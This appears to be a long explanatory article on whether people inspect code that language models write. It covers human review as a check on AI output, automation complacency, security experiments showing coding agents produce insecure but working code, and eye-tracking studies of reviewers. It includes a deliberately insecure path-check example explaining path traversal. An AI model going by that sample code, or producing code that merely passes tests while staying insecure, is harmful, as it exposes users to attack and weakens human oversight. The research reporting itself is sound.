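# Do people inspect the code that language models write for them?

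## What inspecting generated code means

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write computer programs from a description in ordinary words. Someone who knows the programming language can read the code before running it, work out what it would do, and discard it if it would do the wrong thing. Researchers have studied how often people do this, how well they do it, and what happens to the habit as models write more code, though they have often measured rather different things under the same name.

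In an example from *Metadata-Driven AI* (Pawlak, Sulejmani and Cabot, 2026), a user has a table of 10,000 reports of aircraft hitting birds and other animals, which US airports filed between 1990 and 2002. The user asks which five species caused the highest total damage cost. The model gets a description of the table's columns and writes a program of about a dozen lines. The program adds each report's cost to a running total for the species, sorts the totals and keeps the top five. On the real table, it puts Canada geese first, at $15.4 million over 190 strikes.

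The user now has to decide whether to believe that. One way is to read the dozen lines of code, which show, for instance, that an empty cost counts as zero. That may be fine, but if airports often left the cost blank because nobody had worked it out, the totals are too low, by different amounts for different species. (Third on the list are "unidentified medium birds", with 3,372 strikes and only $4.2 million in costs, which could mean many low-cost accidents or many blanks.) A user who reads JavaScript could learn how the program treats blanks from one line of code, but nobody could learn it from the answer alone.

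A person inspects generated code by examining it closely enough to judge whether to use it. Running the program and finding its output plausible does not count as inspection.

### Diffs, pull requests and agents

*Knowledge as Code* (Monperrus, 2026) describes source code, the text of a program, as something that people read to recover what the program means and machines execute. A large project may have thousands of files, so instead of rereading them all after each change, people look at a diff, which shows the lines added to or removed from the existing code. On a shared project, the proposer usually submits the change as a pull request, which asks the project to accept it. In code review, someone else then examines the change and can ask for corrections or reject it. If the reviewer approves, somebody merges the change, or adds it to the shared code, and everyone who builds on that code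 gets it.

*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes code review as a judgment that people make with incomplete information and limited time, relying on who wrote the change. A colleague with a good record in that part of the project gets more trust than a stranger. Authorship is a weaker cue with AI-written code, because the person submitting the change may not understand it and reviewers rarely know exactly which lines came from a model. Some projects and experiments therefore attach a provenance label, which tells the reader whether an AI or a person wrote the code.

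How much of the code a person sees also depends on the tool. A coding assistant, such as the early versions of GitHub Copilot, suggests code while a programmer types, and the programmer accepts, edits or rejects each suggestion. The programmer sees the code a few lines at a time, with the surrounding problem fresh in mind. A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, carries out a whole task. It searches the project's files, edits several of them, runs commands, and may open the pull request itself. Its user may not see the code until the change is finished, and may not have opened the affected files in months.

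Developers are moving towards agents quickly. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, cite two surveys by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, in which the share of developers using agents was 31% in 2025 and 59% in April 2026, though the second survey was smaller. Agents also bring a second thing to check. Midway through a task an agent may stop and ask permission to run a command or open a file. Granting it is action approval, and it is separate from approving the code, since a command can delete data or a file can expose a password without any trace in the finished program. Some people skip the code altogether and build software by prompting alone, which programmers call vibe coding. (The term is slippery. Some researchers use it for any session in which the agent wrote nearly all the code, whether or not the person read it.)

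### The argument from readability to control

Pawlak and colleagues argue for having models produce source code instead of results, because an analyst can read, test and correct the code. Once the analyst has validated it, the code runs the same way every time, and any error left in it is an ordinary programming error that people can find and fix.

A person can change how the program treats a blank by editing one line. When a model answers the bird-strike question directly, its answer comes from its weights, the very long list of numbers that training has set. No one can point to the weight that makes the model treat a blank as zero, or change that one behavior by hand and be sure of leaving the rest alone.

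A model can give different answers to the same question. *Compiled AI* (Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier measurements in which outputs varied by 18–75% even with the randomness setting at zero. In the system it presents, which is intended for work such as medical billing, the model writes the program once and is not used when the program runs. An auditor can therefore trace each decision to a line of code, and engineers can use the testing and security tools they already have. Because the program stays the same, a check made once remains valid, but a fault also causes the same error on every invoice until someone notices.

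Monperrus makes the comparison more systematic with thirteen tests for any medium that holds knowledge, including whether a reader can find and read a given piece, whether someone can correct that piece without changing the rest, and whether anyone can repeat the check later. Code passes all thirteen, and Monperrus holds that it is the first medium to do so, ahead of speech, writing and model weights. But the checking Monperrus describes is mostly done by machines. Code can hold both a claim and the test of that claim, so checking it "needs no human reader". Trooskens and colleagues build on the same idea. Every program in their system must pass four automatic stages (a security scan, a syntax check, a trial run, and a comparison with known right answers). Both papers are good evidence that code is easier to control than weights, but weaker evidence that this control depends on a person reading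 the code.

Weights are no longer quite as closed to inspection as they were, though the reader is another model rather than a person. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) describes experiments in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra worked on weights directly. It named the game that a small network had learned to play, and it raised a small language model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1% by editing 0.016% of its weights. A three-day replication, *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), confirmed the main points but found that models reading the weights of small language models by hand had very limited abilities and relied mostly on rules of thumb. The replication also had two models turn Astra's network for the game Breakout back into a Python program that a person could read and that played exactly the same games.

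The other qualification is that a program can't capture everything a model can do. *Using (Uninterpretable) LLMs to Generate Interpretable AI Code*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that a network nobody understands might write an AI system that people do understand, but says the network may be unable to write a program for every task it can perform itself. The speaker in the talk *Provably Safe AI* is more hopeful, conjecturing that more intelligent networks can export a larger share of their knowledge as code. For now the limit is easy to reach. When Trooskens and colleagues moved from tidy tasks to 5,680 scanned invoices in many layouts, their programs had to call a model again to pick out the fields, and that part of the work once more varied from run to run.

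### From readable code to oversight

Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026), in *From Language Models to Control Policies*, had a model write programs to control a steel rolling mill, which presses a hot slab thinner over a series of passes. They argue, in almost the same words as Pawlak and colleagues, that an expert can inspect each decision, check it against metallurgy and change a threshold before the program goes into use, which a neural network does not allow. They did not run a neural controller for comparison, so they have not measured this advantage. They add that inspection by hand does not scale, because one search produces dozens of candidate programs.

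They also give an unusually clear example of a fault in readable code. Their best program was short and used recognisable engineering rules. An automatic audit proved that it would never press the slab too thin, and it passed every other check whose failure counted as an error. Yet it failed to finish 5 of 42 simulated jobs outside the range of those used to develop it. In one of them, the slab was 5.400015 mm thick and had to reach 2 mm, and the largest reduction the mill allowed was 3.4 mm. The remaining distance exceeded that limit by 0.000015 mm, so the program skipped its finishing step and requested a reduction of half a millimetre instead. The simulator ignored reductions under one millimetre, so the program repeated the same request until the passes ran out. An engineer reading the code might have noticed the fault if they had thought to ask what happens when the remaining distance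 is almost equal to the limit.

So readable code gives a person control only if someone looks at it, understands it, notices the fault, and has the authority and time to stop the change. The mill's engineers might understand the code, but many users of the bird-strike program would not. Pawlak and colleagues present their method as one for people who cannot program, but they also count on the user to check the formula, which such people would find hard. A junior reviewer who spots a problem an hour before a deadline may have neither the authority nor the time to stop the change.

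Hardly any study observes all of this at once. An experiment that gives people a coding assistant and counts the vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker could use) in the code they submit shows whether faults got through, but usually not whether anyone read the faulty lines. Eye tracking and screen recordings are better at showing whether people looked at the code, but poor at showing whether they understood it. A pull request's record shows that someone approved it and how soon, but a careful reviewer and a careless one can leave the same record. Surveys collect people's own accounts of their habits. After an incident, it is clear that a fault got past everybody, but often not whether they missed it, never looked, or looked and had no power to object.

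### Older doubts from research on automation

Psychologists had reasons to doubt that people can supervise machines by watching them long before language models existed. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes industrial plants, with examples from aircraft cockpits, where a computer runs a process that a person used to run by hand, and the person monitors the computer and takes over when something goes wrong. Experiments on vigilance had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a source of information on which very little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

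Bainbridge's more serious objection is about competence. The owners install the computer because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is doing the job well. If the computer considers more factors than the operator can, and faster, the operator cannot follow its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge calls this an impossible task. The knowledge the operator needs also fades, because it develops only through use. Bainbridge worried that the first automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run plants manually, which later operators could not be expected to have.

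Much of this also applies to code. As models improve, their faults become rarer, and reviewing their code becomes more like watching a dial that rarely moves. Programmers who stop writing code may lose some of their ability to judge it. Bainbridge's condition for detailed monitoring is that the computer make its decisions by methods and at a rate the operator can follow. A fast agent editing dozens of files may not meet that condition.

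An important difference is that a diff, unlike a running plant, does not change while someone thinks about it, so a reviewer can take a day over it or ask a colleague. Bainbridge ends by observing that people can be impressive problem solvers without time pressure but are less effective under it. If that is right, how well people inspect code depends largely on whether they have the time, and there is evidence that review is becoming hard to keep up with.

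The second body of work is about attention. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews the experiments on two failings. Complacency is poor monitoring of an automated system, and it appears when other tasks compete for people's attention. Automation bias is a tendency to go along with an imperfect decision aid, so that people miss problems it did not flag or follow its advice when it is wrong. Both affect experts as well as beginners. Simple practice does not cure complacency, and training and instructions do not prevent automation bias, which affects teams as well as individuals.

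If those findings hold for code, they undercut the obvious remedies of using experienced reviewers, telling them to be careful, and adding another reviewer. Whether they do hold is an open question, because the experiments dealt with older automated and decision support systems. Reading a program is slower and more deliberate than watching a display, which might protect people somewhat. But a developer who reviews an agent's work while starting two more tasks is in the kind of situation that produces complacency. Researchers who study coding tools tend to describe both failings as overreliance, which means accepting a system's output more readily than its reliability justifies.

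### What counts as checking

"I checked the code" can describe at least five activities, and the bird-strike program shows how different they are. A user who glances at the program sees that it is short and has the right column names, then moves on. Reading a diff means reading the lines that changed. For a new program this is all of the code, but for an old one it leaves out most of the unchanged code that the new lines depend on. Tracing the logic means following particular values through the program, such as a missing cost in a report or a species name that airports spelled two ways. This is how a person would most likely find the blank that became a zero and decide whether it matters.

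Running tests means running a second program that feeds the first a few made-up reports and compares the resulting totals with the ones the test's author expects. As Monperrus points out, the expectation is written into the test, so if the test's author also thought that blanks should count as zero, the test passes. When one agent writes both the program and its tests, the same misunderstanding can easily end up in both.

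Last, the user can run the program and look at the answer. Geese at the top sounds right, so this check misses the problem with the blanks. But it is the best check available for some other faults. Pawlak and colleagues give the example of next year's file listing costs in thousands of dollars. The stored program confirms that the two columns it needs are present, and runs. The code is as correct as it was before, so reading it would reveal nothing wrong, but a user who saw that geese had cost the whole country fifteen thousand dollars would notice the error at once.

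Inspection is a distinct kind of check, not just a more thorough version of the others. Some people argue that with good enough tests, nobody needs to read every line. Whether or not they are right, researchers need to count each kind of check separately, but studies often combine them or measure only one. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners and asked separately about reasoning through critical cases, inspecting the tests, running the change on one's own machine, and rewriting part of the logic. Wu and colleagues cite earlier research in which developers who found an agent's code hard to review sometimes took passing tests as evidence that it was correct. Other researchers count how often programmers accept a suggestion, which they can do with a single keystroke before, after, or without any of these checks.

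## Security experiments with coding assistants

A program with a security vulnerability usually still works. A login page that lets an attacker in can also work normally for legitimate users, so its author can test it repeatedly and see nothing wrong. Security experiments are therefore good evidence of whether people inspect code, because finding the flaw usually requires reading the code rather than just running it. Someone who accepts a flawed suggestion that runs well either did not examine it closely or did not know what to look for.

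### How often models write insecure code

Early work tested the tool without human users. In *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) tested GitHub Copilot shortly after its release. They wrote 89 unfinished programs, each of which stopped where an obvious continuation could create a well-known kind of vulnerability, and asked Copilot for up to 25 continuations of each. This produced 1,689 usable programs. They checked these with CodeQL, a tool that searches code for known insecure patterns, and read the code themselves where CodeQL could not decide. About 40% of the programs were vulnerable.

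Other researchers still quote that 40%, but it is out of date because Copilot has since changed models. It was also never the rate for ordinary code, because Pearce and colleagues chose places where a mistake was likely. *Lost at C* (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, 2022) mentions another test of Copilot, on general programming puzzles, in which a scanner flagged certain weaknesses in only about 2% of cases.

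*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested six coding agents running current models on 450 tasks built from 150 real vulnerabilities. The researchers removed the code around each vulnerability at three sizes (a function, a whole file, a large part of the project) and had the agents write the missing code from a description that didn't mention security. Two hidden sets of tests then checked whether the code worked and whether it withstood attack. The agents' code worked on 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks. The best agent, running Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, wrote code that both worked and withstood attack on 25.1%. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 89.1% of answers worked and 24.7% both worked and were secure, so a user who stopped checking once the program ran would have accepted a vulnerability in nearly three out of four working answers.

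These tasks are also deliberately hard. Human programmers had already made a mistake in every one of these places, and the researchers favored large projects and complicated fixes. Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, instead used 119 short, self-contained tasks and ran each of 32 models on every task 100 times. Among the newest flagship models, between 13% (OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol) and 28% (Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro) of attempts produced code that worked but was insecure. On the harder tasks, the figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 64%. Code from real agent sessions is a better guide to the everyday rate than either set of tasks.

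Santos de Moura and colleagues also followed seven families of models over three releases each. Newer models wrote more secure code overall, but every family still produced some code that worked and was not secure, and some flaws came back. In one task, the program has to search a text for something the user typed. Earlier flagship models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek wrote a plain text search. The newest ones treat the user's input as a regular expression, a pattern for matching text, which is more sophisticated but lets an attacker enter a pattern that overloads the computer.

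The agents that Wu, Ge and colleagues tested did best when the fix belonged in the code being written, such as a check that a program stays within its own memory (34.3% of attempts both worked and were secure). They did worst when security depended on a policy nobody had stated, such as which data a reply may reveal (0.7%). A person inspecting the code may well know that policy, but they would have to notice that a rule is missing, which is harder than noticing that a line is wrong.

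Agents also write less secure code when the existing code around it is insecure. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) had agents fill the same gaps in two versions of real C and C++ projects, one where similar code elsewhere in the project was secure and one where it was not. On average, the share of secure answers was 35.4 percentage points lower in the insecure version, and for GPT-5.6 Sol it fell from 91% to 42%. The newer GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 showed the effect too. The gap was much smaller, 7.8 points, when agents wrote new web applications next to existing ones that they did not need to consult. When asked to review their own insecure code for bugs, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases. Human reviewers often check whether new code fits the style of the old, which does not help them catch a flaw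 that an agent has copied from a nearby file.

### Students with and without an assistant

None of this shows what happens when a person decides how to use the model's code. For *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2023) recruited people at two US universities and four companies, and ended up with 47 participants. They randomly assigned 33 to work with an assistant and 14 to work without one. Two-thirds were undergraduates, and only 15% wrote code professionally. Participants had up to two hours and a web browser, and knew that the problems were about security.

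The assistant ran on Codex, an early OpenAI model that shares its name with the company's current coding agent. It appeared in a separate window, where participants could type requests and copy its output into their answers. The researchers dropped one of the six tasks because its wording proved too vague, and two raters judged the answers to the other five by hand.

On four of the five tasks, a smaller share of the assisted group's answers was secure. The table also gives the p-value for the assistant's effect after Perry and colleagues controlled for participants' backgrounds, and the threshold for statistical significance.

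| Task | Secure with assistant | Secure without | p-value | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a text (Python) | 21% | 43% | 0.018 | 0.01 |
| Sign a message (Python) | 3% | 21% | 0.166 | 0.02 |
| Open files from one directory only (Python) | 12% | 29% | 0.562 | 0.05 |
| Add a student to a database (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% | 0.279 | 0.04 |
| Write a number with commas (C) | 21% | 14% | 0.254 | 0.03 |

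In the signing task, the digital signature was only safe if the random numbers behind it were hard to predict. The assistant tended to choose a library whose random numbers were too predictable, and the documentation for such libraries often includes a warning about this. One participant got code that would not run, used the error message to find and add a missing line, then wrote some tests and submitted the answer when they passed. This participant took some trouble to check the code, but none of these checks could have revealed the flaw.

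In the database task, the danger is SQL injection. If a program pastes a student's name directly into a database command, someone can enter a name that contains another command, and the database will run it. The safe method sends the name separately, so the database never treats it as a command. Perry and colleagues report that 36% of the assisted group wrote answers vulnerable to SQL injection, compared with 7% of the control group.

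### A check that reads like the requirement

The directory task shows best why a person might look at a flawed answer and approve it. It asked for a function that opens a file but refuses any file outside the directory `/safedir`. One participant first got a function that opened anything, then asked again with the restriction added, and accepted what came back. In essence it was this:

```python
def open_safely(path):
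    if not path.startswith("/safedir"):
        return None
    return open(path)
```

This code looks right. The task forbids access to files outside `/safedir`, and the second line rejects any path that does not start with `/safedir`. The code also passes the obvious tests, opening `/safedir/notes.txt` but not `/etc/passwd`, the file that lists the user accounts on a Linux computer.

Now suppose an attacker asks for `/safedir/../etc/passwd`. The path starts with the right characters, so the function goes on to open it. But to the operating system two dots mean "go up one level", so it enters `/safedir`, steps back out again and opens `/etc/passwd`. The attacker can reach any other file that the program has permission to read in the same way. (`/safedir-old/salaries.txt` gets through without any dots at all. So does a symbolic link, which is an entry inside `/safedir` that points to a file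 somewhere else.)

The remedy is to resolve any dots and symbolic links in the path before comparing it with the directory. Participants who did this either already knew the method or found it while searching the web. Perry and colleagues suspect that participants with an assistant searched the web less.

Someone could understand each of the four lines and still approve the function, since each does exactly what it appears to do. As with the steel mill program, a reader would find the fault only by thinking of the right input, in this case a path with the right beginning and the wrong destination. Santos de Moura and colleagues found that the newest flagships from OpenAI and DeepSeek had improved a lot on path flaws, while every other newest model was still insecure in at least half of its working answers.

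### Trust, copying and editing

After each task, Perry and colleagues asked participants how secure they thought their answer was. The assisted group's average rating was higher than the control group's on all five tasks, although its answers were usually worse.

Within the assisted group, people who trusted the assistant more tended to give less secure answers. On the directory task, those with insecure answers rated their trust in the assistant at 4.0 on average, against 1.5 for those with secure answers. On the signing task the ratings were 3.53 and 1.0, but only one of the 33 participants gave a secure answer, so the 1.0 is one person's rating. It's unclear which way the influence runs. People who trusted the assistant may not have checked its code, or people who already knew the subject may have trusted it less because they could see that its suggestions were poor.

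Perry and colleagues logged every suggestion and compared each final answer with the closest text the assistant had produced. They found that 87% of the secure answers had needed substantial editing, while the insecure ones ranged from near copies to complete rewrites. On the database task, participants without security experience copied 25% of suggestions into their answers, compared with 7% for those with it.

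This is as close as the experiment gets to measuring inspection, and it is a rough stand-in. Someone who read a good suggestion closely and kept it would look the same as someone who pasted it blind. Someone who ignored the assistant and wrote the whole answer alone would look like a very thorough editor. What the 87% does show is that this particular model rarely handed people a secure answer ready to use, so somebody had to improve it. With a better model the figure could drop a long way without anyone reading less. (It is still a reason to make editing easier, as the experimental assistant HiLDe does by offering users alternatives at important choices.)

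### How much weight the result can bear

Perry and colleagues summarize their result as people with an assistant writing significantly less secure code, but their regression gives weaker support for that claim. It estimates the effect of the assistant while controlling for whether people were students, how long they had programmed and whether they had taken a security class. Because testing five tasks raises the chance of a false positive, the researchers applied a standard correction, which compares the smallest of the five p-values with 0.01, the next with 0.02, and so on up to 0.05. None of the five meets its threshold. The encryption task comes closest, with a p-value of 0.018 against a threshold of 0.01, and the estimate for the C task favors the assistant.

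With all five tasks pooled, having the assistant cut the odds of a secure answer roughly in half (coefficient −0.63). The p-value was 0.056, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. Never having taken a security class had an effect of about the same size (−0.65).

Perry and colleagues' simpler comparisons for individual tasks look stronger, but they rest on very few people. The control group had 14 participants, so each one accounts for about seven percentage points. In the signing task, one of the 33 participants with the assistant gave a secure answer, against three of the 14 in the control group (3% against 21%, p = 0.039). That p-value comes from a chi-squared test, which is unreliable with counts this low. Fisher's exact test on the same numbers gives about 0.07.

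The paper also reports the database result inconsistently. The text gives the rate of SQL injection in the control group as 7%, which is one person, but the breakdown of answers puts 21% of that group, or three people, in the "insecure" category, which the paper defines as being open to SQL injection. The difference from the assisted group is significant if the count is one (p = 0.041) but far from significant if it is three (p of about 0.3).

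Still, the assistant probably did make these people's answers somewhat less secure, since the results lean that way on four tasks out of five. It is hard to say by how much, and harder to apply the result to assistants in 2026. The Codex model often answered in JavaScript when people wanted C, and it had no information about the participant's project. A current agent would read the project, run the code and fix its own errors before anyone saw the result.

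### The shopping list

Sandoval and colleagues asked nearly the same question and got a much less alarming answer. They gave 58 students, half of them with an assistant, two weeks to complete eleven functions of a shopping-list program in C. This assistant also used a Codex model, though a less powerful one, and it worked inside the editor, more like Copilot. Three of the researchers spent 66 person-hours reviewing every program together, without knowing which students had had help. The assisted students made severe security errors at a rate no more than 10% above that of the others.

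Sandoval and colleagues make a different kind of claim from Perry's. They borrowed a test used in drug trials to check whether a side effect is at most a certain amount worse than without the drug. They set the limit at 10% because medical researchers often do, and they accept that the choice is a matter of judgment.

They also counted errors per line of code, while Perry and colleagues counted the people who gave a secure answer. The assisted students wrote longer programs, averaging 281 lines against 248. If both groups made errors at the same rate per line, the assisted students' programs would each contain about 13% more errors, and a single error may be enough for an attacker.

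The tasks probably matter more than the statistics, though. In C the programmer manages memory by hand, and most of the errors are small lapses that people often make without an assistant. Most of Perry's tasks depended on one piece of knowledge, such as which library to use or how to pass a name to a database. If the assistant chooses wrongly, only someone with that knowledge will object. Perry's one C task, for which people could rarely get usable C out of the assistant, also showed no clear difference, so the two experiments had consistent results for C.

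Sandoval and colleagues also traced where the assisted students' errors came from. The students had written 63% of them, and 36% were in suggestions they had accepted. Whether 36% is a lot depends on how much of the code came from suggestions. One second-year student accepted, unchanged, a suggestion that turns an item on the list into a line of text. The code passed the basic tests, but it writes the item's name into a space of limited size without checking the length, so a long enough name overwrites whatever is next to that space in memory. The only hint of a limit was a constant set to 100 at the top of the file. A student who carefully read only the suggested line could easily have missed the problem.

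### Confidence without an assistant

The finding about confidence is probably the most influential result of Perry's experiment, because a tool that makes people's code worse and makes them surer of it would be particularly dangerous. But the assistant can only be the cause of this misplaced confidence if people without one judge their own code better, and a newer experiment casts doubt on whether they do.

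Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, hired 44 professional developers through a freelancing site. Each did two Java tasks, one with Copilot and one without. One task was to set up an encrypted connection to a server. The other was to let a desktop program count the unread messages in a user's Gmail inbox, with the user's consent, through a sign-in system called OAuth. Both tasks require the programmer to use ready-made security code and switch on the right protections. The researchers told everyone that they would assess security, and excluded five people for breaking the rules, for instance by apparently using AI on the task they were meant to do without it.

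Copilot helped people get their programs working. All the connection programs worked with or without Copilot, but people finished in 14 minutes on average with it and 26 without it. On the harder Gmail task, 20 of 22 people succeeded with Copilot, compared with 10 of 22 without it.

No program was fully secure in either condition. For example, none of the connection programs checked that the server's certificate matched the server they were calling, so an attacker intercepting the connection could present their own certificate and listen in. Unlike the flaw in the path example, this one is a missing check, so a reader has no bad line to find.

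Most participants still believed they had solved the tasks securely. On the connection task, 77% of those who worked without Copilot said so, compared with 64% of those who used it. On the Gmail task, the figures were 77% with Copilot and 64% without. Slightly fewer participants acknowledged that their program was insecure when they used Copilot (one versus three on the connection task, and two versus five on the Gmail task), but Mousavi and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of Copilot on these self-assessments.

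Programmers can be badly overconfident about security even without an assistant, so Perry's result is weak evidence that AI causes the overconfidence. AI may still have an effect. Mousavi and colleagues had only 22 people in each condition, so they could have missed a moderate one. Because nobody wrote a secure program, they also couldn't test whether Copilot made people worse at telling secure programs from insecure ones. In addition, Copilot was running on GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

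People may think a program is more likely to be secure if it works, though neither experiment tested this. That would fit the Gmail task, where Copilot raised both the number of working programs and people's confidence. If they do, assistants could increase overconfidence just by helping more people get their programs to run.

The Gmail task also shows how an assistant can do harm without making anyone's code less secure. A flawed program has to run before it can expose an inbox. Flaws were as common with Copilot as without it, but twice as many people using Copilot had a working program that they might have put into use.

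According to Mousavi and colleagues, Asare and colleagues had 25 students and professionals write C with Copilot and found that it improved security only on the more complex problem. Together with the shopping list experiment, this makes it hard to argue that assistants reliably make people's code less secure. It seems better to ask how much the effect depends on the task.

### What people ask for

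Only seven of Mousavi's 44 participants mentioned security in a prompt to Copilot, and five of those had copied the wording from the task description. The other two raised it deliberately. One asked Copilot to review a finished program for security and got sensible advice about storing credentials, but did not act on it. The other told Copilot to act as a security expert. The code in its first answer accepted any certificate, and Copilot corrected this when the participant asked it to double-check.

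The researchers later added a request for a security review to the end of 38 of the recorded chats. On the connection task, Copilot corrected 13 of 14 programs that allowed outdated encryption and added the missing certificate check in 42% of cases. On the Gmail task, it gave some advice about storing passwords and tokens but missed the other flaws.

For *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 professional developers about security, then observed 14 of them doing a programming task with Google's Gemini. The paper reports in one place that 12 of the 14 left security requirements out of their first prompt, and elsewhere that all of them did, even though they had just been interviewed about security. Bappy and colleagues conclude that developers who used to think about security as they wrote code now leave it to the review afterwards, when they have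 less time and apply it less consistently.

Two of the 14 developers caught a security problem that the task had not mentioned. One was working on a page for editing user profiles. Gemini's code took the user's identity from the request, so anyone could change another person's profile by sending a different user ID. This developer spotted the problem immediately from the code, one of the few clear cases of successful inspection in these experiments. The other asked Gemini whether any security concerns remained and learned of a type of attack they hadn't considered. The remaining 12 either did not review the code for security or were satisfied with code that still had vulnerabilities.

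People don't ask for secure code, which matters because asking helps. Wu, Ge and colleagues reran four of their agents with one extra sentence telling them to make the code secure and free of plausible vulnerabilities. The share of answers that were both working and secure rose from 24.7% to 46.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol and by about 16 percentage points for two of the others, while DeepSeek's model hardly changed. Adding the sentence takes little effort, but even the best of the four failed to produce working, secure code on more than half of the tasks, and a user who had typed the sentence might feel less need to inspect the code.

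Bappy and colleagues also sorted the developers into three groups, by whether they started work before, during or after the spread of AI tools, and found that group did not predict how well they handled security. The two who caught problems came from different groups, as did those who missed them. But with 14 people and two successes, the study could only have detected a very large difference. The groups are also hard to interpret, because the one for people who started before 2022 includes two developers listed as having two years' experience in late 2025 or early 2026. Nobody in the study had more than five years' experience, so it doesn't show how someone with twenty would do.

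The sessions were also low-stakes. One developer was satisfied with Gemini's code at the time but admitted they wouldn't have been in a real job.

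## Experiments on reading and reviewing code

In the security experiments, researchers could seldom tell whether someone had read a flawed line and thought it was fine or had never looked at it. Better training might help in the first case, while in the second people mainly need a reason to look. Some researchers have therefore used eye trackers to study programmers as they review code.

### What an eye tracker records

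An eye tracker, often a small bar below the screen, records where a person's eyes are pointing, typically 60 times a second. Software then matches each point to the word or symbol that the editor is showing there. When people read, their eyes rest on one spot and then jump to another. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, count a rest of more than 200 milliseconds, or about twelve readings in a row, as a fixation, and take it to mean that the person is processing what is there. A reader's dwell time on a passage is the total length of the fixations within it.

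Saccades are the jumps the eyes make between fixations. They are shorter when a reader goes through code piece by piece than when they skip over some of it, so the average length of a reader's saccades, in pixels, measures how finely they scanned the code.

One function in Perry's experiment was meant to open files only inside `/safedir`. A careful reader will fixate several times along the line that checks the path, with short jumps between fixations, while someone skimming may fixate once on the function's name and once on the last line. An eye tracker can easily distinguish these two readers, but its record may look the same for a careful reader who goes on to approve the function and one who is working out that two dots in the path would get past the check.

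Khojah and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment by Chandrika and colleagues in which reviewers who looked longer at faulty code tended to find more bugs. Looking longer may help reviewers find bugs, or reviewers may keep looking at a bug once they have spotted it.

### Telling people that a model wrote the code

In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), 28 people, most of them students, had to check and repair three small Java programs: a puzzle about finding the path across a grid with the lowest total, a calculator with buttons, and a system for managing zoo animals. Copilot wrote the faulty parts. The researchers adjusted its prompts until the code contained a representative set of twelve bugs, and they left the prompts in the programs as comments. Participants had 20 minutes per program and could ask Copilot for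 help, but could not search the web.

The researchers told a random half of the participants that Copilot had written the code, and told the other half nothing about its source. Of the 14 people in the second group, 11 said afterwards that they had not realized an AI was involved, even though one of the bugs gave a lion feathers. So people may not notice that they are reading a model's code, at least when they have no reason to wonder about it.

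The two groups also worked differently. In this table, the times and counts are averages per program.

| Measure | Told | Not told | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of bugs fixed | 57.7% | 44.6% | 0.042 |
| Total fixation time | 254 s | 207 s | 0.050 |
| Searches through the code | 4.6 | 2.8 | 0.078 |
| Uses of Copilot | 11.2 | 6.1 | 0.093 |
| Time reading the instructions | 48.6 s | 67.4 s | 0.029 |
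| Self-rated effort | 6.4 | 5.6 | 0.042 |

The first row matters most, because it measures whether people found and fixed the bugs. Each group had 168 chances to fix a bug (14 people with 12 bugs each). The informed group fixed 97 and the uninformed group fixed 75. The informed group did better on eight of the 12 bugs and worse on one.

The searches included jumping to where the program defines something and listing the other places that use it, which is how a person traces the logic of code across files. People who knew that a model had written the code seem to have done more of this, and they found the work harder.

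However, the evidence for most of these differences is weak. Tang and colleagues call results with a p-value below 0.10 "partially significant", and they compared the groups on more than twenty measures. About two of these would meet that threshold by chance even if the information had no effect. The bug-fixing result narrowly meets the stricter 0.05 threshold.

Tang and colleagues think the informed group did better partly because its members paid more attention to the prompts and compared the code with them. This is plausible, because people who know that a comment was the model's instruction can use it to tell what the code should do. But the ratio Tang and colleagues report in support, time on code to time on comments, was higher in the informed group (0.233 against 0.179), which would mean that this group paid *less* attention to the comments. It would also mean that both groups looked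 at the comments at least four times as long as at the code. The paper most likely gives the ratio the wrong way round.

Participants relied heavily on running the code, whether or not they knew where it came from. On average, they ran a program to see its output about 7.5 times per task and used the debugger, which steps through a program line by line, about 2.4 times. Eleven of the 28 said they began by reading all the code to understand what it did. Some gave up on repairing the worst parts and rewrote them from scratch, which one participant wished they had done sooner.

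The experiment is also old for this field. The paper's sample logs date from autumn 2022, and 20 of the 28 participants had never used Copilot before. Current models would be unlikely to give a lion feathers, and programmers now have much firmer expectations of AI code, some of which may be wrong.

### Human code with an AI label

If people review a model's code differently, it could be because the code is different or because they believe a model wrote it. Khojah and colleagues isolated the effect of the belief by using no AI-generated code. They took Python code from two popular open-source projects, in versions from before October 2021, so nobody could have used ChatGPT or Copilot to write it. They cut it down to four files of about 77 lines each and marked some passages as AI-generated.

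The label was a comment above the passage that named a fictional tool, CodeForgeAI, and gave a date and the prompt that had supposedly produced the code. The editor also highlighted the passage. There were seven such passages, from 2 to 25 lines long. Each participant saw two files with labels and two without, and the researchers rotated the files so that each passage was labeled for some participants and unlabeled for others.

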